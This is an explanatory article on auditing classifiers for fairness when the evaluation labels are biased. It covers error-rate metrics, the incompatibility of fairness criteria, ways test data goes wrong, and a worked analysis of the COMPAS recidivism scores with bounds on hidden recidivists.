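# Auditing classifiers for fairness when the test data is itself biased

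## What a fairness audit measures, and how its test data can mislead it

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and to refuse. Many classifiers first compute a numerical score and then apply a cut-off. A fairness audit of a classifier already in use compares its decisions or its errors across groups of people, most often by race, sex or age. The auditor takes a set of records (the evaluation data, or test data), looks up what the classifier decided for each person, and calculates the same statistic for each group. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) treats this as an estimation problem, in which the auditor picks a metric, estimates it within each group, subtracts one estimate from the other, and works out how much of the difference could be chance. The classifier satisfies the fairness criterion if the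 difference is zero.

All of this assumes that the records are accurate. But clinicians may have missed an illness more often in one group than in another. Police files record arrests rather than offences, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor who scores a classifier against such records can find a gap where none exists, or overlook a large one, even when the arithmetic is correct.

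### The confusion matrix and the metrics

The arithmetic starts from the confusion matrix, a table that counts people by the classifier's decision and by outcome. The one below shows a screening classifier that flags people for follow-up, applied to an invented group A of 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill.

| Group A | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Healthy | 80 | 720 | 800 |
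| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The auditor draws up one such table per group and reads the metrics off it. For group A:

- The base rate is the share of the group with the outcome: 200 of 1,000, or 20%. It describes the people, whatever the classifier does.
- The selection rate is the share the classifier flags: 240 of 1,000, or 24%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among people without the outcome: 80 of 800, or 10%.
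- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share missed among people with the outcome: 40 of 200, or 20%. One minus the FNR is the true positive rate (TPR), here 80%.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share with the outcome among people flagged: 160 of 240, or 66.7%.

The false positive rate (FPR) is easily confused with the positive predictive value (PPV). In the notation of *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the FPR in group g is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g) and the PPV is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g), where Ŷ is the decision, Y the outcome and G the group. In disease screening, the FPR is the share of healthy people who are flagged, and the PPV is the share of flagged people who are ill. A healthy person worried about a needless biopsy has reason to care about the FPR, while a clinic deciding whether the flags are worth acting on will look at the PPV.

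Fairness criteria require some quantity to be equal across groups. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). Demographic parity requires the same selection rate, regardless of outcomes. Calibration applies to scores. Under the definition in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), the proportion of people with a given score who have the outcome must match the proportion predicted, within each group. For a yes-or-no classifier, the nearest counterpart is equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups.

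The four-fifths rule, from 1978 US guidelines on hiring tests, supplied a rough threshold for demographic parity. Federal enforcement agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), generally treated a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). An employer that hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7, below the threshold of 0.8. Agencies could still count a smaller gap as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and might not count a larger one if it rested on small numbers or if a recruiting drive had made one group's applicants atypical.

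The ratio has since lost its legal standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, and on 8 December the EEOC rescinded its hiring guidelines, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). But National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) pointed out in July, when the rescission was still a plan, that employers would remain liable under Title VII for selection procedures with an unjustified disparate impact. The ratio is also still used as a yardstick outside the guidelines.

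When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot meet all of these criteria at once. Write p for a group's base rate, and the cells of the confusion matrix imply

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

an identity that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) confirms on a simulated population with base rates of 50% and 30%. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different p, their FPRs must differ. Or keep the screening classifier's TPR at 80% and its FPR at 10%, and apply it to a group in which only 10% are ill. The PPV falls from 66.7% to 47.1% and the selection rate from 24% to 17%, so equalized odds holds while the other two criteria fail. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova published the best-known proofs in 2017, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites later work showing that every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and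 calibration conflicts. Perfect prediction reconciles calibration with equalized odds, as *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves, but even a perfect classifier selects each group at its own base rate and so breaks demographic parity. There is a narrower way out in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which asks for calibration from the scores and equal error rates from the decisions that follow from them, two separate outputs. The quarrel over COMPAS, a US recidivism score, was in large part a quarrel over which of these criteria should give way.

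### The true outcome and the recorded outcome

The matrix above requires knowing who is ill, but in practice the auditor has only recorded data. Y* denotes the true outcome, such as whether a person is ill, and Y denotes the recorded outcome, or label, such as a diagnosis code. The metrics that matter use Y*, but an auditor can compute only those that use Y.

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, conclude that equal performance on a test set is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal performance in reality. Biased labels can create a measured difference where none exists, or hide a severe disparity. An auditor cannot resolve this by analyzing the same data further. If clinicians have diagnosed an illness in 20% of one group and 10% of another, the lower figure may reflect missed diagnoses or a healthier group, and the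 records fit both explanations. Petersen and colleagues call label bias fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data.

Auditors need something from outside the data to decide whether a gap between groups is real, and often they rely on an assumption. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that the dataset is a distorted picture of a "fair world". In one version of that world, the outcome is equally common in every group. In another, called "We're All Equal", people with the same attributes have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group, so base rates can still differ. A ten-point gap in diagnoses would prove distortion under the first version but could be real under the second. The records can show that some combinations of assumptions are inconsistent, but not which combination is right, and auditors who don't state an assumption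 have usually still made one.

### Five ways the test data goes wrong

Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that differs in rate or direction between groups. Petersen and colleagues give medical examples, such as gender bias in mental health diagnoses and the underdiagnosis of coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small vessels that is believed to affect mainly women. Label bias distorts every metric that uses the outcome, including FPR, FNR, PPV and calibration. It does not affect measurements of demographic parity, which compare selection rates and use no outcome.

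Label errors can distort an audit even when they don't lean in one direction. Suppose a clerk flips 10% of one group's labels at random, from ill to healthy and from healthy to ill. With the screening classifier's true rates, that group's measured TPR drops from 80% to 58.5%, because 80 healthy people are now labeled ill and the classifier correctly classified most of them as healthy. Random noise of this kind is common in chest X-ray datasets, and Petersen and colleagues cite work that found the most noise among the oldest patients.

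A proxy target is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as medical cost for medical need. Records of a proxy may be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses university grades as its example. The admissions office cares about a student's potential but observes grades, and discrimination may have given students of equal potential unequal grades. Proxy targets affect the same metrics as label bias, and much of the literature treats them as a form of it. The repair differs, though, because correcting clerical errors in cost data will never turn it into a measure of need, whereas another variable in the same database might be a better proxy.

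Labels can also be selective, meaning that outcomes exist only for people who received a certain earlier decision. A university, for example, sees grades only for the students it admitted. If its old admissions policy was harsh on a group, only a small and unrepresentative part of that group has labels. Selective labels also limit which metrics an auditor can compute. If a lender refuses everyone its classifier flags as a likely defaulter, the auditor can compute the share of approved applicants who defaulted, known as the false omission rate, but not FPR, FNR or PPV, which depend on what the refused applicants would have done. The auditor can still compute selection rates if the lender kept the refused applications. A standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, weights each labelled person in inverse proportion to their chance of receiving a label. Rateike and colleagues note that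 this method becomes erratic when that chance is small, and it cannot help when the chance was zero.

Missing or guessed group membership makes every metric less accurate, including demographic parity, because all of them require dividing people into groups. When nobody recorded race, an auditor may infer it from names or addresses. If the guesses are wrong for a random 20% of people in two groups of equal size, each guessed group contains 20% members of the other group, and a true ten-point gap in selection rates appears as six points. If the errors correlate with income or neighbourhood, the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true one.

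In the United States such data may become scarcer. The EEOC's December vote also ended the annual reports in which employers with at least 100 workers gave the race and gender of their staff. WGAU expected major companies to keep collecting the figures, however, and several states require similar reports. Under the 1978 guidelines, if an employer kept no figures on impact and a group was underrepresented in its workforce compared with the local labour market, the agencies could infer adverse impact from the missing records.

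An unrepresentative sample contains the wrong mix of people. Favier and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used a system to choose which recipients to audit, leading to false accusations against thousands of parents. The system's dataset relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have been more willing to report a foreigner than a Dutch neighbour for the same offence.

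A skewed sample distorts demographic parity. If a group like A has 200 ill and 800 healthy people, and half of the healthy ones are missing from the test data, the classifier flags 160 of the ill and 40 of the remaining healthy. The measured selection rate is then 200 out of 600, or 33%, instead of the true 24%. The FPR and FNR do not change, because the auditor computes them separately among the healthy and the ill. This holds only as long as a person's chance of being in the sample depends only on group and outcome, which is how Favier and colleagues model selection bias. Data from a specialist hospital whose patients mostly have advanced, easily visible disease would inflate the TPR too.

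| Flaw | Selection rate (demographic parity) | FPR and FNR (equalized odds) | PPV and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Unaffected | Distorted | Distorted |
| Proxy target | Unaffected | Measured against the wrong outcome | Measured against the wrong outcome |
| Selective labels | Unaffected if refused cases are on file | Unknown for people without labels | Unknown for people without labels |
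| Missing or guessed group | Distorted | Distorted | Distorted |
| Unrepresentative sample | Distorted | Safe only if inclusion depends on group and outcome alone | Distorted |

### A fair classifier that fails and an unfair one that passes

A second group, B, also has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are truly ill. Clinicians missed 100 of those 200, so the records list them as healthy. Group A's records are correct. The audit tests two classifiers. The "equal" classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, and it flags ill people in group B at the same rate whether or not clinicians had diagnosed them. The "unequal" classifier performs the same as the equal one in group A, but in group B it flags only 10% of the ill people whom clinicians missed.

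| Group B | People | Flagged by the equal classifier | Flagged by the unequal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, recorded as ill | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, recorded as healthy | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Healthy, recorded as healthy | 800 | 80 | 80 |

The test data labels 100 people in group B as ill and 900 as healthy. The equal classifier flagged 160 of the 900, and 80 of those 160 are ill people whom the clinicians missed. The auditor counts all 160 as false positives, so B's measured FPR is 160/900, or 17.8%, against 10% in A. The auditor would naturally report that healthy people in B are almost twice as likely to receive a false alarm. If the developer responds by raising the cut-off for group B until the measured FPRs match, the classifier will miss some ill people it used to find.

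The unequal classifier passes the audit. In group B, it flags 80 of the 100 people recorded as ill, a measured TPR of 80%, and 90 of the 900 recorded as healthy, a measured FPR of 10%. Both rates equal group A's. But it flags only 90 of the 200 people in B who are actually ill, so its true TPR there is 45%.

| | Group A, both classifiers | B, equal: measured | B, equal: true | B, unequal: measured | B, unequal: true |
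|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| FPR | 10% | 17.8% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| PPV | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 24% | 17% | 17% |

The unequal classifier flags 17% of B and 24% of A, a ratio of 0.71, and its measured PPV is lower in B. Both gaps are clues to its unequal error rates, but a classifier with equal error rates would produce the same figures in a group where 10% are ill, which is the base rate in B's records. An auditor who knows the incompatibility results could therefore wrongly attribute both gaps to a difference in base rates.

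The two cases differ in whether errors in the records are correlated with the classifier's errors. In Favier and colleagues' formal model of label bias, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true outcome and the group. This fits the equal classifier, which is why its measured TPR is correct, but it does not fit the unequal one. Perhaps some patients in B have unusual symptoms that clinicians overlook, and a model trained on the clinicians' diagnoses misses them too. This is plausible because many classifiers learn from the same kind of record that auditors later use to test them.

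### Why random splits and larger samples do not help

Developers routinely test a classifier on a random part of their data that they held out from training. This guards against overfitting, where a model memorises its training cases and does badly on new ones. It doesn't guard against errors that run throughout the data. A random tenth of B's records will list about half of the ill people in B as healthy, just as the other nine-tenths do. Researchers who audit chest X-ray classifiers have argued over this point.

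A biased model can even look well calibrated on the held-out records. Suppose clinicians miss half the cases in B, regardless of anything else about the patients, so that the recorded chance of illness for anyone in B is half the true chance. Suppose also that the model can tell the groups apart, which is realistic, since Petersen and colleagues note that a patient's sex is clearly identifiable from a chest X-ray. A model that learns the records perfectly will give a B patient with a true risk of 60% a score of 30%. In the held-out data, 30% of such patients have a diagnosis, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. If the cut-off for follow-up is a score of 30%, patients in A get follow-up once their true risk reaches 30%, but patients in B don't get it until theirs reaches 60%.

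A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for false records, so more data makes a biased estimate look more reliable without correcting the bias. The equal classifier's measured FPR in B is 17.8%, based on 900 people, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 15.3% to 20.3%. With a hundred times as many people, the interval would shrink to about 17.5% to 18.0%. Both intervals exclude the true value, 10%.

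### Better data, bounds and simulation

Auditors have three general ways to respond: obtain better data for some of the cases, bound the error, or simulate it.

An auditor can learn a lot from better data on a few cases. Suppose the auditor draws 90 people at random from the 900 in group B whom the records list as healthy, and has them properly examined. About ten will turn out to be ill. The equal classifier will have flagged about eight of the ten and the unequal classifier about one. That difference is enough to tell the classifiers apart, though not to estimate either rate closely. Somebody has to pay for the examinations, and they must be more reliable than the original diagnoses. A more reliable test sometimes exists, such as a biopsy for a skin lesion, but there may be none for whether a person committed an offence.

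An auditor can put bounds on a metric without new examinations by stating how wrong the records might be and working out the lowest and highest values consistent with that. Suppose an outside survey shows that 100 of the 900 people in B recorded as healthy are ill, but not which ones. The unequal classifier flagged 90 of the 900. If none of those 90 is ill, its TPR is 80/200, or 40%; if all of them are, it is 170/200, or 85%. The same reasoning gives 40% to 90% for the equal classifier. Both ranges contain the true value, but they overlap too much to rank the two classifiers. The auditor can narrow them by assuming that the clinicians' misses were unrelated to the classifier's decisions. This puts both TPRs at 80%, which is correct for one classifier and 35 points too high for the other. Sensitivity analysis, a compromise between these two approaches, varies the assumed error step by step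 to find how much of it would overturn the audit's conclusion.

In a simulation, researchers start with data whose labels they trust, or generate data, then add errors of a known kind and measure how the metrics change. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses this approach to test a method for finding label bias, on face images whose labels mark regions of pixels. When one group's labels were shrunk by 25% and then by 50%, the estimated label error rate in that group rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and then 15.0%, while the other group's stayed near 3%. The signal weakened when the labels were eroded completely, even though this was the worst corruption. The method also found an elevated rate on real skin images with no added errors, which the paper treats as a sign of possible bias and not as a measurement of it.

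A simulation's results depend on the kind of error its designers chose. In a simulated lending example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), every fairness constraint that relied on the biased outcome failed when tested against the true outcome. Enforcing demographic parity, which does not use outcome data, removed all the measured disparities. According to the work, this success was an artefact of shifting one group's outcomes by a uniform amount, and it does not carry over to measurement bias in general.

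## Recidivism scores checked against arrests

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It turns a questionnaire and a criminal history into a score from 1 to 10. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

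ProPublica's 2016 article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists tested the scores in Broward County, Florida. They obtained two years of scores from the sheriff, matched them to court records, and checked whether each person was arrested again within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

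| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Re-arrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had missed white defendants far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica called this bias against Black defendants. Northpointe's researchers replied that flagged defendants in both groups were rearrested at similar rates (similar PPVs), a property known as predictive parity. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also found no racial bias in the tool and blamed ProPublica's result on faulty statistics. Both sides could be right about their numbers, because the groups' base rates differed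 (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants), and no imperfect classifier could then have equalized both the error rates and the PPVs.

Northpointe defined recidivism as a fingerprintable arrest followed by a charge, and ProPublica's journalists used much the same definition, so neither knew who had actually reoffended. The journalists also found that scores were matched to the wrong criminal records in 3.75% of the 400 cases they checked. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later showed that they had applied the two-year cut-off incorrectly and kept too many recidivists in the dataset, which made the overall re-arrest rate 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake changed the positive predictive value but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, as expected when a sample over-represents one outcome.

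### Whom the arrest records miss

Even accurate arrest records leave out people who committed an offence and were not caught. If police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, the re-arrest label is racially biased.

The evidence for this is strongest for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite figures in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. That is nearly three times as many arrests per user as for everyone else. They also cite estimates that Black and white people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, while police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate.

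Many evaluators of risk tools have switched to violent re-arrest as a cleaner outcome because police have less discretion over violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The records include the offender's race even when nobody was arrested.

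| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

This gap is the reverse of the one for drugs, and geography explains much of it. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and within each area the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounts for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate is much lower for Black offenders. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons why arrest rates are lower where more offenders are Black: police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and residents who distrust the police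 may cooperate less. When they controlled for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size and even sign depending on which crimes they included.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai disagree, arguing that the bias against Black people extends to violent offences, partly because Black people make up a larger share of arrests for violent crime than of convictions. This comparison provides some evidence about the quality of arrests, but it doesn't show how many offenders in each group escape arrest. The two papers also describe the same research differently. Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger studied crimes that a Black and a white person committed together. The 2021 paper reports that the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested, while the 2026 article cites the work for a chance more than twice as high. The incident files provide more direct evidence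 on the question, but they are missing many violent crimes because victims reported only about two in five to the police in 2019.

COMPAS's general score is meant to predict any new misdemeanour or felony. The Broward County labels therefore mix offences for which the bias probably runs in opposite directions, and nobody has measured the net error.

### Putting hidden offenders into the table

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) works out what an auditor can still conclude without knowing the number of "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended but have no new arrest on record. Its approach comes from causal inference, where researchers often report how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

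The analysis assumes that there are no false arrests, so everyone recorded as a recidivist did reoffend. It also assumes that the records for one group, here Black defendants, are correct. Fogliato and colleagues call both assumptions implausible and adopt them to keep the exposition simple.

Let α be the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists. COMPAS gave some of them low scores (a share α0 of all white defendants) and flagged the others (a share α1), so α = α0 + α1. The recorded confusion matrix counts each hidden recidivist as a non-recidivist, so correcting it means moving that person to the recidivist row without changing their score.

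| White defendants | People on record | Recorded share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recidivist, scored low | 1,139 | p00 = 0.464 | p00 − α0 |
| Non-recidivist, flagged | 349 | p01 = 0.142 | p01 − α1 |
| Recidivist, scored low | 461 | p10 = 0.188 | p10 + α0 |
| Recidivist, flagged | 505 | p11 = 0.206 | p11 + α1 |

The true metrics follow from the last column:

- True FPR = (p01 − α1) / (p00 + p01 − α)
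- True FNR = (p10 + α0) / (p10 + p11 + α)
- True PPV = (p11 + α1) / (p01 + p11)

Once the auditor fixes α, only the split between α0 and α1 is unknown. Each metric moves in one direction as the split changes, so the bounds lie at the two extremes. If COMPAS scored every hidden recidivist low (α1 = 0), the true FPR and FNR are at their highest and the PPV stays at its recorded value. If it flagged every one of them (α0 = 0), the FPR and FNR are at their lowest and the PPV is at its highest. The bounds are sharp, meaning that they cannot be narrowed without a further assumption. They hold as long as α exceeds neither p00 nor p01, because the hidden recidivists in a cell cannot outnumber the people in it.

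### White defendants in Broward County

Some commentators attributed the unequal error rates to unequal re-arrest rates, and expected the disparity to fade in a population where both groups offend equally. Fogliato and colleagues test this by setting α to 0.12, which raises the white reoffence rate to the 51% recorded for Black defendants. In ProPublica's counts, 294 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest would then be hidden recidivists.

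| | Hidden recidivists flagged | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, as recorded | – | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| White, α = 0.12 | none of 294 | 29.2% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| White, α = 0.12 | 69 of 294 | 23.5% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| White, α = 0.12 | 154 of 294 | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.2% |
| White, α = 0.12 | all 294 | 4.6% | 36.6% | 93.6% |
| Black, as recorded | – | 44.9% | 28.0% | 63.0% |

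The true white FPR lies between 5% and 29%, compared with a Black FPR of 45%. The true white FNR lies between 37% and 60%, compared with a Black FNR of 28%. Neither range includes the Black rate, so equal offence rates would not have given equal error rates at this cut-off, whatever scores the hidden recidivists had. Barenstein's correction hardly affects this result. If the surplus recidivists were spread evenly over both groups and all scores, removing them and again equalising offence rates gives a white FPR of 9% to 28% and a white FNR of 35% to 62%.

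Larger values of α don't help either. For the white FPR to reach 45%, about 710 white defendants would have to be hidden recidivists, all with low scores, and the white reoffence rate would then be 68%. The white FNR can't fall to 28%, because hidden recidivists lower it only if COMPAS flagged them, and COMPAS flagged only 349 white defendants who had no new arrest. If all 349 had reoffended, the FNR would still be 35%.

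This result is for COMPAS at a cut-off of 5, and other classifiers behave differently on the same data. Fogliato and colleagues also tried a higher COMPAS cut-off, an ordinary logistic regression, and two classifiers built to equalise error rates. Neither the higher cut-off nor the logistic regression could reach parity for any α up to 0.2. The two classifiers built to equalise error rates could once α passed 0.08, and one came close to parity on all three metrics at 0.12.

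### When the true gap is smaller than the recorded one

An auditor may care less about exact parity than about whether the arrest data exaggerate the disparity. For the FNR, the answer turns on an odds ratio. The true white FNR is lower than the recorded one, and the gap with Black defendants therefore smaller, only if

odds that COMPAS flagged a hidden recidivist ÷ odds that it flagged an arrested recidivist > 1.

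COMPAS flagged 505 of the arrested white recidivists and missed 461, so the odds in the denominator are about 1.1 to 1. COMPAS would have to have flagged more than 52% of those who reoffended without being arrested. Fogliato and colleagues think this unlikely. The way the score works supports their view, because prior arrests raise it and people who are good at avoiding arrest will tend to have fewer of them.

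The FPR gap, by contrast, shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists, the rate at which it flagged white defendants with no new arrest. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so at least one of the two gaps must be as large as the records show, or larger. If the flagged share lies between 23% and 52%, both gaps are larger. The share probably falls in this range if hidden recidivists look riskier on paper than people who did not reoffend but less risky than those the police caught. This weakens the critics' argument that error-rate gaps are an artefact of differing base rates, since equalising the base rates most plausibly widens the gaps.

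### Northpointe's measures under the same test

Northpointe had also defended COMPAS by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist. The AUC is about 0.69 for both races when arrests define recidivism. Fogliato and colleagues bound the true AUC for white defendants by assuming that the hidden recidivists are either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring people without a new arrest. With α at 0.05, the true AUC lies between 0.63 and 0.76. With α at 0.12, it lies between 0.51, barely better than chance, and 0.84, which is very good. That range is too wide to be of much use to an auditor.

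Calibration results are more sensitive to hidden recidivism. The usual test fits a logistic regression of re-arrest on score and race, and the tool passes if race is not a statistically significant predictor. COMPAS passes, but it may fail if 4% of white defendants are hidden recidivists, depending on their scores, and at about 7% it fails whatever their scores are. A second test compares the two races' re-arrest rates at each of the ten score levels. COMPAS passes that one too (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden recidivists, less than 1% of the white defendants, are enough to make it fail if they all have a score of 8. When Fogliato and colleagues capped the hidden recidivists at each score in proportion to the arrested ones there, to prevent such clustering, the number needed rose only to 30.

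If white reoffenders escape arrest more often than Black reoffenders, a white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with the same score. A tool that looks calibrated on arrests would then be too harsh on Black defendants or too lenient on white ones.

Data from Pennsylvania show how missed arrests could also make a calibrated tool look miscalibrated. The state's sentencing commission had noticed that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues had no access to the tool, so they trained a similar one on the commission's records and tested it on 55,031 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, of whom 65.4% were white. The new tool also seemed to overestimate white risk, and the score-level test decisively rejected calibration. But 1,001 hidden white recidivists, placed at the right scores, would remove the miscalibration. The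 records show 13,552 white recidivists, so police would need to have missed only 6.9% of the true total. With α above about 0.13, the tool could even be underestimating white risk. If the commission lowered white scores in response, it would widen the difference in how the two groups are treated, possibly to fix an error that exists only in the arrest data.

The length of the follow-up affects calibration too. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) compared how soon Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS risk group were re-arrested. The researchers shuffled the race labels many times to learn how large a gap chance alone would produce at any point in the follow-up. They found no significant gap early on, but one emerged in the low-risk group after about nine months and persisted among people with identical scores. Two auditors who chose different follow-up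 periods could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same tool. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and social support may explain the gap. But because they measured re-arrest, a higher chance of arrest per offence for one group would produce the same pattern, since arrests take time to accumulate.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The bounds for white defendants don't depend on the records of Black defendants, so an auditor who doubts both sets can compute a range for each group, but the comparison between the groups becomes much looser. Suppose that 10% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, which again makes the offence rates equal, now at 61%. The Black FPR could then be from 31% to 56% and the white FPR from 0% to 37%. These ranges now overlap, so parity in FPR is possible, though only if nearly all the hidden Black recidivists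 had high scores and nearly all the hidden white ones had low scores. The FNR ranges, 23% to 40% for Black defendants and 43% to 67% for white defendants, still don't overlap. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that with errors in both groups, an auditor can't determine even the sign of the true gap without limits on all four unknowns, α0 and α1 for each race.

Correcting for false arrests moves people the other way, from recidivist to non-recidivist. If 5% of Black defendants had a new arrest for something they didn't do, the true Black FPR would be between 41% and 50% and the true FNR between 20% and 31%. The offence-rate gap to be explained would fall from twelve percentage points to seven, but parity still couldn't be reached.

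The true values are probably well inside all these bounds, because the extremes behind them seem unrealistic. Fogliato and colleagues constructed a case in which every hidden recidivist has a high score, but they call it highly contrived. In it, a single yes-or-no trait divides the defendants. Everyone with the trait reoffends and 40% of them escape arrest, while every reoffender without it is arrested. In simulations where the chance of being caught rose or fell smoothly with risk, the hidden recidivists were always spread over both halves of the scores.

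The ranges narrow to single values if we assume that police miss the same fraction of white recidivists whatever their characteristics, because COMPAS then flagged hidden and arrested recidivists at the same rate. With α at 0.12, the values are those in the row with 154 people flagged: an FPR of 16%, an FNR of 48% and a PPV of 77%. The FPR gap grows from 21 points to 29, and predictive parity, the basis of Northpointe's defence, no longer holds. But the arrest data can't confirm the assumption, which is doubtful for a label that covers both armed robbery and drug possession, where policing varies by neighbourhood.

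### Where α could come from

The auditor chooses α, the fraction of recidivists whom police miss, and the method works out what follows. Estimating α from the arrest data requires further assumptions, which heavily affect the result. Fogliato and colleagues tried two standard estimators. The first assumes that some defendants in each group are certain to reoffend, so if even the riskiest have a predicted chance of arrest below 100%, missed arrests must account for the shortfall. It put α at 12% to 18% for white defendants, depending on the prediction model. The second assumes that a defendant's recorded characteristics fully determine whether they reoffend, and it gave about 55%. The share of white defendants who reoffended would be 45% if police missed 13% of recidivists and 87% if they missed 55%.

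Police incident files can't supply the number either, because they have no offender identifiers. α depends on whether a person was arrested at least once during the follow-up, which differs from the chance of arrest per offence. If that chance is 20% in one group and 10% in another, and arrests are independent, someone who commits one offence is twice as likely to be arrested in the first group. Someone who commits five has a 67% chance of at least one arrest in the first group and 41% in the second. An auditor would therefore need to know how often people in each group offend.

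In self-report surveys, people report the offenses they committed, including those that did not lead to arrest. The Pathways to Desistance study, for example, followed young offenders in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues warn that most such surveys cover young people in a few places, so applying the results to older defendants elsewhere requires care.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai matched and reweighted defendants in the COMPAS data so that Black and other defendants had similar recorded characteristics, and found a remaining racial gap of 12% to 19%. They suggest that this gap may approximate the bias in arrests, noting that an earlier study found a similar gap, about 11%, in who is held before trial. If they are right, a fairness constraint that lowers accuracy in predicting re-arrest may not lower accuracy in predicting actual crime. However, the gap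 measures arrest bias only if defendants with similar records also offend at similar rates, which can't be checked from the records. The similar gap in detention adds little support, because detention is a court's decision and has its own causes.

### Inferring the hidden labels

Another approach replaces the range with a best guess for each person. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, treat the true label as a hidden variable and fit a probabilistic model of how it produced the recorded one. The model makes two independence assumptions: that the hidden "fair" label is equally common in every group, and that errors in the recorded label depend only on the hidden label and the group.

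The model can't learn anything without the second assumption. Choi and colleagues explain that countless versions of the hidden label would then fit the data equally well, including one unrelated to everything on record. The same assumption means that police miss a constant fraction of each group's recidivists. Because the model sets the offence rates equal and the miss rate constant, it returns one answer, whereas a sensitivity analysis would give a range for every α.

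*A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023) turned the model into an auditing tool. The model estimates the probability that each person's hidden label is positive, given their characteristics, group and recorded label. The auditor can then draw new labels from these probabilities, or leave the data unchanged and use the probabilities as weights when computing the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

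The method worked well on synthetic data, where the true labels are known. One classifier had a true TPR gap of 19.7 points between groups. The estimated gap was 4.1 points using the recorded labels and 17.4 points using the sampled labels. But the test favoured the method, because the errors in the synthetic labels were group-dependent, as the model assumes.

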